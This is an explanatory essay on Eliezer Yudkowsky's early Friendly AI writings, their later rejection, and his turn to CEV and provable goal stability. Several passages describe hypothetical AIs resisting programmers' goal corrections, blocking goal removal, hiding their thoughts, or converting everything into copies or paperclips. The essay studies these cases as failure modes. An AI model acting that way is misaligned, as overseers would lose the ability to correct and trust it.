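# Why Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected his early AI designs, "Creating Friendly AI" and "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence"

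## What the two documents proposed

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a largely self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, best known for arguing that a machine much smarter than people could destroy them unless its builders get its goals right in advance. In his early twenties he wrote two long documents, both of which he later rejected, on how to build such a machine safely. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI; Yudkowsky, 2001) dealt with the machine's goals and how it could keep the right ones while rewriting itself. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI; Yudkowsky, 2002) dealt with the mind that would pursue those goals.

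Yudkowsky wrote both documents as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute itself planned to build a *seed AI*, a program that understands its own design and can improve it, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. Programmers would write and teach the seed, but the program would create most of the finished mind. Yudkowsky expected the AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, and he thought the first AI to do so would hold nearly absolute physical power. He wanted that AI to act as a "Transition Guide" that would safely develop nanotechnology and its successors and guide humanity through the Singularity, the name he and others gave to the arrival of minds greater than human.

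Early readers argued over these plans on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started and ran. The name stands for Shock Level 4, the top of his scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they shock people. Virtual reality is near the bottom of the scale and the Singularity is at the top, so members were expected to accept already that superhuman AI was possible. They read the documents as they came out and emailed their objections. The institute published CFAI itself, and comments from mailing lists were the closest thing the document had to peer review.

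### Friendly AI without rules or restraints

CFAI began in September 2000, when Yudkowsky stopped work on a paper called "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write a small companion piece about making the AI friendly. He released it for open comment on 18 April 2001 in a post to the Extropians mailing list for transhumanists (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). By then it was 740 kilobytes of text, compared with 360 for the rest of the parent paper. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June 2001.

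"Creating Friendly AI" opens with two endorsements. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". K. Eric Drexler, author of the nanotechnology book *Engines of Creation*, said the Singularity Institute had begun to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in people's picture of their future.

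Yudkowsky called an AI that can make plans in the real world "Friendly", with a capital F, if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term describes the AI's conduct and does not imply friendly feelings. The AI must stay Friendly however intelligent it becomes, which rules out any method that works only while it is unintelligent or misinformed. His working assumption was that a Friendly AI should help people get what they choose and prevent what they suffer against their will. One of his quick summaries was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". At the extreme, he imagined a "Sysop", a superintelligence running all the matter in human space like an operating system, under which harming someone without consent would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics.

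Yudkowsky thought content was a small part of building a Friendly AI. Getting an AI to make one particular decision correctly is a problem of content. Getting it to learn what is Friendly is a problem of acquisition, much like other learning problems in AI. Getting it to *want* to learn is a problem of structure, which he considered unique to Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky argued that a list of prohibitions would not make an AI friendly. A rule that no AI may ever kill a human would forbid giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who had knowingly asked for it, and he asked whether a doctor who gave it would be unfriendly. Skeptics told a story about an AI that sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. He replied that the story works only because everyone present, including the skeptic, already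 knows that this behavior is unfriendly. He wanted the AI to have whatever people use to make such judgments, so that it could handle cases nobody had listed. He also thought it nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, so the design had to survive an error in any particular rule.

He thought restraining the AI by force was no better. A seed AI can read and rewrite its own code, so it may remove any restraint that its goals give it no reason to keep. His test for a safety feature was whether the AI would put it back if somebody deleted it. He thought people wanted to restrain the AI because they pictured it as a captive person. Selfishness and resentment in people are products of natural selection, and an AI would have no such history. The Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI* gives his example that a young AI under attack might never think of hitting back unless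 someone had programmed the impulse in. With no resentment to suppress, the programmers could aim for what he called unity of will, in which they and the AI want the same outcome and therefore the same precautions.

One such precaution was a "flight recorder", a complete log of every input to the hardware, timed to the clock tick, from which investigators could rebuild the AI's exact state at any past moment. An AI that turned hostile might decide to hide its thoughts and then hide them very well. But investigators could use the recorder to go back to the instant before it hid anything, so the AI would have to defeat every analysis tool that people might ever invent. Yudkowsky doubted that the institute could afford a flight recorder, at least at the start. A cheaper version was for the AI to help build a tamper-proof, readable log of its own thinking.

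### Goals as guesses about something outside the AI

The AI has one *supergoal*, a goal it values for itself, which is Friendliness. It pursues other goals only because it believes they lead to Friendliness. For example, it improves itself because it predicts that a better AI will help people more, and if it stopped believing this, it would no longer want to improve itself. The AI never has to override a competing goal for the sake of Friendliness, because it has no desire for anything that it doesn't expect to lead there.

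A mistake therefore does the most damage in the supergoal. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. He protests that he meant something else, and the AI replies that changing its goal would mean fewer copies. By the same reasoning, an AI with three goals would resist losing one. It predicts that its future self will achieve all three if it keeps them but only two if the programmers remove one, so it blocks the removal. An obvious patch is to give the AI a higher goal of satisfying the programmer, but in the next version of the story the patched AI offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction.

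Yudkowsky called his remedy *external reference semantics*. The AI treats Friendliness as something outside itself, and its current description of Friendliness as an approximation that may be wrong. An AI that instead pursues "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains" can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. An AI that pursues a fixed description gains nothing by doing this, but it will defend the description against its own programmers. If the AI pursues the thing that the description approximates, it has no reason to do either.

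What the programmers tell the AI then becomes evidence, and the AI weighs it by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new information arrives. Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. An AI gives probability 0.70 to one reading of its supergoal and 0.30 to the only alternative. It expects a programmer to object with probability 0.1 if the first reading is right, and 0.9 if it is wrong. The programmer objects. That could have come about in two ways, with weights 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the probability of the first reading falls to

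$$\frac{0.07}{0.07 + 0.27} \approx 0.21$$

and the AI switches to the other one.

Given the same numbers, the AI should want to hear the objection. If it acts without asking, it has a 70% chance of acting on the right reading. If it asks and follows the answer, that chance rises to 90%, because it gets things right whenever the first reading is correct and the programmer stays quiet (0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63) or the first reading is wrong and the programmer objects (0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27). Silencing the programmer would therefore make the AI twenty percentage points less likely to succeed by its own standard. But if the AI's goal is "correct by definition", it starts at probability 1 and the objection leaves it there. The AI then gains nothing by asking, and it fills the universe with copies of the programmer as before.

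Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is 90% sure some act is Friendly, and he counts 100,000 possible worlds. In 9,000 of them the act is unFriendly and the programmer says so, while in only 9 the act is Friendly but the programmer calls it unFriendly. One typed sentence from the programmer therefore raises the probability that the act is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%. The increase is this large mainly because the AI believes that programmers hardly ever condemn a Friendly act.

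He also warned against implementing only the arithmetic. Suppose a designer takes a system with several goals of adjustable strength and relabels the strengths as probabilities. Unless the designer is very careful, whatever event adjusts the numbers will become the real goal, and the system will short out as before.

### When the programmers are wrong

The AI learns from its programmers that their statements are good evidence. Yudkowsky recognized that this is circular but accepted it, arguing that a circular assurance does no harm if it is true. The circularity still limits how much the AI can trust the programmers. If a mature AI studies human nature and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers are too biased to judge their own reliability, none of their statements can carry more than 99.8% confidence. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, almost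 everything they taught it falls into doubt at once, which Yudkowsky called a philosophical crisis.

Part of his answer was to give the AI the reasons behind its goals as well as the goals, a scheme he named *shaper/anchor semantics*. A *shaper* is anything that produces a moral conclusion or modifies another shaper. It can be a principle such as moral equality, or something deeper, such as the human habit of demanding a reason for every exception. Yudkowsky gives the example of a proposal that people whose surnames begin with P should count for half as much as everyone else. People reject it because they see no reason for the difference. An AI that had learned only a list of verdicts couldn't judge the proposal if surnames were not on the list, but an AI that had learned the shaper could work out the answer. If a programmer based a moral claim on a sound principle and a factual mistake,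 the AI could also keep the principle, correct the mistake and draw the conclusion the programmer should have drawn.

Programmers use an *anchor* when they cannot give their full reasons. They mark an act as undesirable and admit that they are not sure why. If the one argument they offered fails, the AI keeps the mark and looks for a valid reason that may still exist. Yudkowsky did not expect much from this search in a young AI, whose early guesses about human philosophy might be useless or right only by luck.

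*Causal validity semantics* extends the idea to the design as a whole. Suppose an AI means to type "friendly" and a stray "q" lands after the "r". It deletes the "q" because the letter wasn't part of its plan. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to view its own creation the same way. The programmers had an intention, and a chain of causes led from that intention to the code. Anything that went wrong along the way is an error like the stray "q", whether it was a typo, a bit flipped by radiation or a badly conceived goal system. This lets the AI repair faults that its goals never mention, including faults in causal validity semantics itself. If a later researcher wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, starting from an utterly different philosophy, and turned out to be right, the AI should recognize that its makers would have wanted the better design and rebuild itself to match.

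The proposal rests on a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Tracing the causes back far enough leads to a universe with no life in it and nothing valid to start from. Yudkowsky discussed this problem at length and admitted he was "still slightly shaky" on what the AI should do if no objective morality exists.

An AI that accepts correction can still do a great deal of harm before it is corrected. In the third telling of the mommy-and-daddy story, the AI has causal validity semantics and gladly agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest. *Injunctions* are meant to prevent such harm. An injunction is a rule that the AI adopts in advance and applies without reconsidering it in each case. An *ethical injunction* holds even when breaking it seems right, because a mind that finds an argument for breaking the rule is more likely to have gone wrong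 than to have found a real exception. One example forbids the AI to hide its thoughts from the programmers. Another would make it shut down in an orderly way if it ever reasoned that none of its goals had value. Yudkowsky did not see these rules as constraints forced on the AI, since it could check the probabilities and agree.

In the last version of the story, the AI has ethical injunctions and better external reference semantics. It has also been through several "wisdom tournaments", exercises in which it works out how it would have handled a crisis with a worse design. It still suspects that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. But it remembers having misread goals before and judges that a ten-second delay does far less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake, so it asks before acting.

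### Five levels of mind

CFAI took its account of how the AI thinks from an earlier document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. LOGI gives a fuller account. Yudkowsky (2002) announced a draft of LOGI in *PAPER*, a 21 April post to the Extropians list. The draft was a chapter for a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing under the working title *Real AI*, which came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, a notice on the website of Drexler's Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky said that everyone had been waiting for a general theory of intelligence and called the draft "the Singularity Institute's shot at the problem".

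"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" opens with a criticism of "physics envy" in AI research. Yudkowsky thought that researchers had spent fifty years looking for one simple principle, such as logic or parallelism, from which intelligence would follow. He held that human intelligence instead comes from many specialized parts that depend on one another, as the organs of a body do.

He took this view from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's account of complex adaptations. If an eye needed five separate genes, for retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurred in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a working eye. Natural selection cannot sustain an organ that works so rarely, so complex adaptations end up almost identical in every member of a species. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study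 what all human minds share much more than what makes one person a little cleverer than another. He did not want them to copy the whole brain, because evolution has no foresight and built general intelligence out of parts that had already proved useful for something else.

LOGI sorts the parts into five levels and uses a triangular light bulb as its running example. When Yudkowsky first tried to picture one, he saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges, and he estimated that the image formed in less than a second. He offered this to introduce his terms, not as evidence.

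The bottom level is code, or neurons in a person, and nothing at that level is about bulbs or triangles. Above it are the sensory modalities, such as vision, which pick out features like edges and surfaces. Yudkowsky proposed that they also run in reverse, from high-level features down to fine detail, to build mental images. The next level is concepts, such as "triangular" and "light bulb". These are patterns abstracted from experience, and the mind can use each one both to recognize an instance and to change a mental image. The fourth level is thoughts, each of which combines concepts for a single occasion. To imagine a triangular light bulb, the mind has to work out that "triangular" applies to the bulb's shape, not its color. A flat triangle does not fit a solid bulb, so the mind imagines a pyramid instead. It then smooths the pyramid's edges, because people know that sharp glass is dangerous.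 Deliberation, the top level, is a sequence of thoughts in pursuit of a goal, such as working out how to manufacture the bulb.

Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's failures on attempts to build a high level of organization without the levels beneath it. He compared these attempts to the work of a team that does not know how a computer adds, and so enters the sums of all eighteen billion billion pairs of 32-bit numbers as separate facts.

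Yudkowsky planned the AI's teaching with the same worry in mind. If a programmer wrote a detector that fires at five objects, the AI could count billiard balls, but not groups of balls or its own thoughts unless the programmer had provided for those too. He preferred that the AI build the concept itself, by learning that pegs do not vanish, that one peg fills one hole, and that a match is complete when nothing is left over. It would then recognize five things by pairing them off exactly with a remembered group of five. By changing one step of this procedure, it could form the concepts "more than five" or "the same number as". The lessons would take place in small virtual worlds, and he suggested giving the AI a sense for billiard balls, for a 100-by-100 Go board, or for program code, which was the hardest of the three.

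Humans have no sense for code, but Yudkowsky hoped that an AI with one could see two differently written programs as the same algorithm as directly as people see a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn. Such an AI would be well placed to work on itself. He also listed hardware advantages. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in under a second takes fewer than 200 sequential steps, while a computer can run hundreds of millions in that time. Computers also store and retrieve data without loss, calculate with great precision and keep traces of what they have executed. The brain has its own advantages, chiefly its enormous parallelism and its tolerance of error, whereas a single flipped bit will often crash a program. An AI's design would have to make up for these.

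Yudkowsky gave the most weight to the advantage of recursive self-improvement. Most of the human brain evolved before there was any general intelligence to use it. An AI, by contrast, could use whatever intelligence it had, even if weak at first, to help build the rest.

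## What Yudkowsky said was wrong, and when

Yudkowsky criticized these documents in a notice on his homepage, a few mailing-list and blog comments, and a series of autobiographical essays from September and October 2008. The essays also criticize an earlier plan of his, from 1997, for an AI that would work out the right morality for itself. Most of his harshest words are about that plan. He says much less about "Creating Friendly AI", and his opinion of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" fell in stages.

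### The record of statements

Yudkowsky's homepage has the broadest disavowal. He asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." An older version of the notice called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and described 2002-2003 as "an iffy call". CFAI came out in June 2001, so the notice covers it. LOGI dates from spring 2002, in the doubtful period. One reader of the older version objected that most of Yudkowsky's important writing on AI was old, and asked which ideas he had given up and what had replaced them, which the notice did not make clear.

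Yudkowsky was more specific about LOGI. In 2002 he had announced the draft as an attempt at a general theory of intelligence. Four years later Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, praised the chapter on the SL4 mailing list. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, replied that many of his opinions had changed, though he still considered LOGI a "decent hypothesis" about how *human* general intelligence evolved (his emphasis). So by the time the chapter was printed in 2007, he was defending it as a theory of human intelligence, a much narrower claim than his original one.

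Yudkowsky made his bluntest remark later, probably in December 2009, on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of his essays. In a thread about the institute's visiting fellows, a hostile commenter demanded to see technical work and asked whether Yudkowsky was updating "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (LOGI) or starting again. Yudkowsky answered, "LOGI's out the window, of course," and added that anyone who had read through the site could have guessed that. He also said that he could not yet write a Friendly AI, and that there was no use writing code before knowing which code to write.

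The evidence that Yudkowsky rejected CFAI by name is second-hand. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong thread from about ten years after CFAI was published, someone asks whether it is still worth reading. One participant replies, "Eliezer says no, but Anissimov disagrees," referring to Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute. Another mentions Yudkowsky's "insistence that it is obsolete" and agrees with him, but knows people at the institute who think CFAI makes important points that appear nowhere else.

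After the institute was renamed MIRI, it reissued CFAI with nothing on the title page or in the abstract or preface to suggest that Yudkowsky had changed his mind. His preface still recommends reading it all straight through. According to the same LessWrong thread, another of his early texts, the "Singularitarian Principles", did have a large "obsolete" label at the top.

### The 1997 plan, and Friendliness as a patch

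In the 2008 essays he wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky calls his past selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001" and so on. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructs the argument by which Eliezer1997 convinced himself that building a superintelligence of any kind was the right thing to do.

The argument starts by asking whether life has any meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, and that possibility makes no difference to any decision. He put this in words, but it is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, *U* the value of an action if it does, and *c* the value of everything if it doesn't. Then the expected advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one is

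$$p\,[U(\text{build}) - U(\text{don't build})] + (1-p)\,[c - c]$$

The second term, for the case where life has no meaning, is always zero, so only the case where life has meaning counts. Humans have argued for millennia about what that meaning is without settling it, but a superintelligence could find the answer and act on it. By this reasoning, an objector who said the machine would kill everyone was claiming either that extinction was right, in which case it should happen, or that nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build the machine.

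Yudkowsky later noticed that he had set *c* at zero and thought this significant, though 100 would have worked just as well. He had been thinking of utility as a substance that outcomes contain. In decision theory, utility only records preferences, so adding the same amount to every outcome changes no choice. His worse error was to assume, without thinking to state it, that any mind that worked out what it *should* do would have to do it, and so whatever compels an arbitrary mind must be what people mean by "right". Without that assumption, a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and have no motive to follow it.

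Yudkowsky answered the standard objection that an "ought" can only come from another "ought" by saying that, by the same reasoning, a real thing can only come from another real thing, so nothing exists. He grouped morality with consciousness and existence as problems too hard for humans, and guessed that the solution might involve new physics, perhaps quantum mechanics with time loops. In 2008 he regarded all this as trying to plan around things he didn't understand. He had also excused himself from defining "intelligence" or "meaning" because he thought earlier definitions had missed the point, and had felt justified in hurrying because nanotechnological weapons might arrive first. He later concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence on a best guess, however good the reasons for rushing.

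Yudkowsky introduced Friendly AI to repair this argument. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls that in 2000 it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life was meaningless. On his own premises that preference carried no moral weight, since nothing is right in a meaningless world. But people who held it would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would presumably want to live whether or not life had meaning, and Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should never have cause to regret it. People's preferences can therefore make outcomes differ in the second bracket of the formula too, so that bracket no longer cancels. Yudkowsky began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case a superintelligence could not derive its motives from pure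 logic.

Yudkowsky says his reasons for starting hardly mattered, because he now had to think about morality as something a programmer would have to put into a machine, and he got better at this with practice.

In Yudkowsky's telling, "Creating Friendly AI" belongs to the period when he still treated Friendliness as a contingency plan. This let him give up his 1997 view gradually, conceding a 10% chance that he had been wrong and later a 20% chance, without ever having to say that he *had* been wrong. He dropped a 1999 plan for an open-source "Manhattan Project" of self-modifying programs, but the institute still intended to start coding as soon as it had enough money. He had discarded the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. By his later standards, he should then have stopped and rethought everything he had built on it.

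"Creating Friendly AI" fits this account fairly well, since its shutdown rule covers the case where an AI decides that none of its goals has value. But the criticism is about why Yudkowsky wrote the paper and what he planned to do next, so a designer could accept all of it and still think external reference semantics was a good idea.

### LOGI and the third example

His objection to LOGI is to the design itself. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that in 2002 he believed he was writing about AI and opposed making it humanlike, though he still looked to the human brain for inspiration. After the draft went online, a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked very similar to his view of human intelligence. LOGI's five levels described human thinking, and Yudkowsky had not proposed different ones for the machine. Gilliam asked whether he was staying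 too close to human intelligence.

Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and said it was probably too difficult. He thought such a mind might be possible in theory, but that human engineers couldn't understand something so alien while building it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse, one he had since heard many times from others. He argued that if you really understand how something works, you can usually rebuild it in a different shape. He gave the example of people who suppose that a flying machine needs feathers because they don't understand flight.

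This criticism is fair, though LOGI did warn against copying the whole brain. It offered no principle for deciding which human features an AI could do without. *My Naturalistic Awakening* doesn't supply a design unlike the human mind either.

Yudkowsky says, with some embarrassment, that he changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write and never finished. Its plot depended on a mindless physical effect that forced a particular outcome to occur. If event C has to happen, then B, which leads to C, has to happen first, and so does A, which leads to B. To an observer, events would seem to be steered toward C by a planner, even though there is none.

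Until then he had compared only two cases, natural selection and human intelligence, and it was natural to see them as opposites. Natural selection is blind and has to try everything out in reality, while human intelligence can look ahead. The story gave him a third case, and he asked what all three had in common. His answer was that each is an *optimization process*, which he defined as a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

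AI researchers had long described intelligence as achieving goals, so it isn't obvious that this was new. One commenter on the essay, who had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms, didn't see why it mattered. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people imagine a person when they hear the word "goal". Once they picture someone who wants things, it seems sensible to ask whether the AI will be wise enough to judge between its goals, or will realize that they aren't what the programmers meant. Those questions don't make sense for the physical effect in the story, because it just produces C.

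The question about what the programmers meant is close to CFAI's causal validity semantics, though Yudkowsky doesn't draw the connection in the essay. CFAI did propose a mechanism to make the AI care what its programmers meant. Yudkowsky's new way of thinking doesn't rule out such a mechanism, but it implies that the mechanism alone must make the AI care, since no amount of general intelligence will.

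He could now distinguish an optimizer's model, which connects possible actions to their outcomes, from its utility function, which ranks those outcomes. The function can change while the model stays the same, so the same machine could steer the future toward any outcome. In 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure", but only now was he confident that a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. He reexamined his 1997 goal system and concluded that, insofar as it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into generic tools: computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He doesn't spell out the steps, but he probably reasoned that an AI looking for an unknown purpose would first collect whatever is useful for almost any purpose, and would go on collecting if it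 never found one.

A commenter called Roko objected that Yudkowsky had become too taken with the idea, and that not every mind is an optimizer of this kind. He gave the example of a toy program that outputs A, then B, then A again, forever. Assigning values to the two states can't explain why it keeps switching. Another commenter replied that the program maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to an alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if you can assign values to whole histories, everything counts as a utility maximizer and the description is empty. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected utility maximizers, but said the insight stood anyway. It does stand for his verdict on the 1997 design, which depends only on a powerful optimizer with a bad target being possible, even if many minds are of other kinds.

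### Why he stopped

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates his realization to "late 2002". He says he avoided telling himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have inflated his importance. He also refused to take comfort in having no code to run, since he had fully intended to write it. He concluded that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet."

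He had not said so in 2001 partly because of status. AI researchers got credit for having code, or for being ready to write it once they had funding, but not for wanting to build a general AI and still trying to find out what they were missing. He gives more weight to a failure of imagination. He had written about the risk of a fundamental mistake and argued for tolerating it, without ever feeling that it could happen to him. He compares himself to a teenager who admits that car crashes kill people but still doesn't wear a seat belt. He had also been comparing his project with its rivals, although being better than them would not keep it from failing.

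E. T. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* did much to change Yudkowsky's standard. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he had always found Bayes' theorem obvious, and CFAI depends on it heavily, but he had used it as one good tool among others. Jaynes presented probability as a set of laws, under which every legitimate method gives the same answer and a wrong answer can be traced to an illegitimate step.

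An old puzzle he discusses in the same essay shows the kind of precision involved. A mathematician has two children. If you ask her whether at least one is a boy and she says yes, the chance that both are boys is 1/3. Suppose instead that she simply remarks that at least one is a boy, and that a parent with one of each is equally likely to mention either. Two boys have a prior probability of 1/4 and always lead to that remark. One of each has a prior of 1/2 and leads to it half the time, so the chance of two boys is now

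$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + (1/2)(1/2)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

People who give different answers are assuming different things about how she came to speak, and once they state their assumptions, they have nothing left to argue about.

Yudkowsky had argued with other would-be AI builders, who all had different plans and defended them by saying they saw no reason the plans would fail. He realized that "that seems like a good idea" was no better a defense when he used it himself. From then on he would accept a design only if he understood the problem well enough to see that it could not be solved any other way. Nothing in his theory of Friendliness met that standard. His old theories "weren't even on a track leading to this standard", so he threw them out. "Creating Friendly AI" must be among them, though he doesn't name it in the essay. This is his most general criticism and in some ways the least informative,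 because an idea can fall short of proof and still be right.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that the new policy had its own danger. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who waited would probably be beaten to it. He also thought that people working on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. Another commenter replied that there was no point in being first with a plan you didn't know was good. This answers Legg's point about the race but not his point about needing a design, which the commenter partly granted by saying that thinking about how to build an AI might teach something about Friendliness.

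### How far to trust the dates

Yudkowsky wrote all this about six years after the event. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says he isn't sure what order things happened in, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He doesn't know whether he read Jaynes before or after his moment of recognition, and he names the idea of an optimization process as the turning point only "if I had to pick a moment". He also says he missed the flaw in the 1997 design for six years, which would put the discovery in 2003 if taken literally.

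A commenter on that essay remembered the change as coming "about a year earlier", and recalled feeling intense relief when CFAI appeared in late 2000 or early 2001. The commenter's dates are a little off too, since CFAI first went out for comment in April 2001. The relief suggests that the commenter was remembering when Yudkowsky began to take Friendliness seriously, which he places in 2000 and 2001. His break with LOGI can't have come that early, because Houston (2002) commented on the draft in *RE: PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, posted to SL4 on 8 April 2002, and Gilliam's objection came after the draft went online.

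Late 2002 is therefore plausible for the private change of mind, but there is little public evidence of it. Another commenter found a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would be glad to see research on enhancing human intelligence if someone would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year. He thought nobody would, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", so the institute was working on AI. The commenter couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his realization. As late as May 2004, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) presented his new account of what a Friendly AI should aim at as an "update" to part of the existing theory.

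Yudkowsky's reliance on memory is a bigger weakness in his account than the dates. He says in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that reading his old work is too painful, and that he doesn't trust his reconstruction of it. So when he writes that in 2001 he wasn't sure a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips, he is describing how confident he remembers being. But CFAI's story about the copies of the programmer already depended on much the same outcome.

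## What he worked on instead

Yudkowsky kept planning to build an AI for years after he decided that he didn't know how. He set out to replace the design before he gave it up. *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, a recruiting document in circulation by 2005, still described a plan for a very small team to build an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle the whole range of problems people can) based on "LOGI's successor". In December 2005, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, a regular critic of the institute on SL4, described its plan as an AI plus a mathematical proof that the AI's main goal would never change. He added in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that the institute had published no details of the proof.

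In 2008, the year of Yudkowsky's essays about his mistakes, the institute joined Goertzel's company Novamente in funding the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Goertzel took the title of director of research. Goertzel described this in an October 2010 blog post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also carried. By then the institute had dropped OpenCog, and its own researchers were not trying to build anything. Yudkowsky had also thrown LOGI "out the window", but he still hoped to spend a year or more studying mathematics, work out a decision theory for self-modifying systems, and then write the AI and run it.

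Yudkowsky kept the same goal, but he now wanted to know, before anyone wrote code, what the AI should aim at and how its builders could be sure it would keep aiming at that. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* dates the institute's turn to these questions to around 2003.

### What the AI should aim at

In his May 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems. The first was to maintain an *invariant*, meaning that the AI's goal stays the same while the AI rewrites itself. He considered this "relatively straightforward" in theory. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder. The hardest problem was to find a framework for the invariant that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species".

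His example is an AI that learns to make people smile. It may acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well, and later cover the solar system with them. Nobody would notice during training, because the AI can then only produce smiles on people's faces, so both goals lead to the same behavior. If the programmers also had a correct proof that the AI would never change its goal, it would make smiley faces forever. Yudkowsky lists this among the easy ways to exterminate humanity, where people have a theory good enough to keep an AI's goal fixed but don't understand which goal they have chosen.

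Hibbard took the example as a criticism of his own proposal, which was to base an AI's values on human expressions of happiness. He objected that it assumes a superintelligence would be worse than an ordinary person at telling people from dolls and drawings. He also noticed that in the same paper, Yudkowsky's AI is expected to recognize human screams. But the AI in the example can know that a drawing is not a person and still make drawings, if its goal counts them. Better recognition would help only if someone had tied the goal to the AI's best understanding of human happiness, and nobody knew how to do that.

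To explain what he thinks the AI should aim at, Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his *volition*, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Working out a person's volition usually takes more than supplying one missing fact. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that his real reason is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

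Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everyone. The AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together", and it acts where the results agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so CEV is not a majority vote. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to read, the young AI should leave the question pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

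Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) replaced CFAI's definition of Friendliness. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, summarizes the old definition as requiring the AI to know most people well enough to divide their minds into "panhuman", "gaussian" and "personality" layers, and then converge on a "normative altruism" drawn from everyone's panhuman and gaussian layers. CEV did not replace CFAI's goal system, and the two would have been compatible. Fred wants the diamond and is only guessing which box it is in. CFAI's AI similarly wants Friendliness and treats its current description of Friendliness as a guess, so a designer could have made CEV what that description was meant to capture.

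Yudkowsky didn't think it was urgent to decide what a Friendly AI should want. He compared people who argued about it to revolutionaries in cafés planning the victory party. He thought the designer's intentions would make no difference until somebody solved the technical problems.

### Why he wanted a proof

*Provable Friendliness* aimed to give mathematical grounds for trusting an AI before anyone ran it. The proof would show that the AI's goal survives when the AI rewrites itself. It would not guarantee that everything the AI does will turn out well, because the programmers would still have to pick a good goal.

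A seed AI may rewrite itself a great many times, and each rewrite is a chance to damage the goal. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. If every rewrite preserves the goal with probability 0.999, the chance that the goal is intact after a thousand rewrites is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

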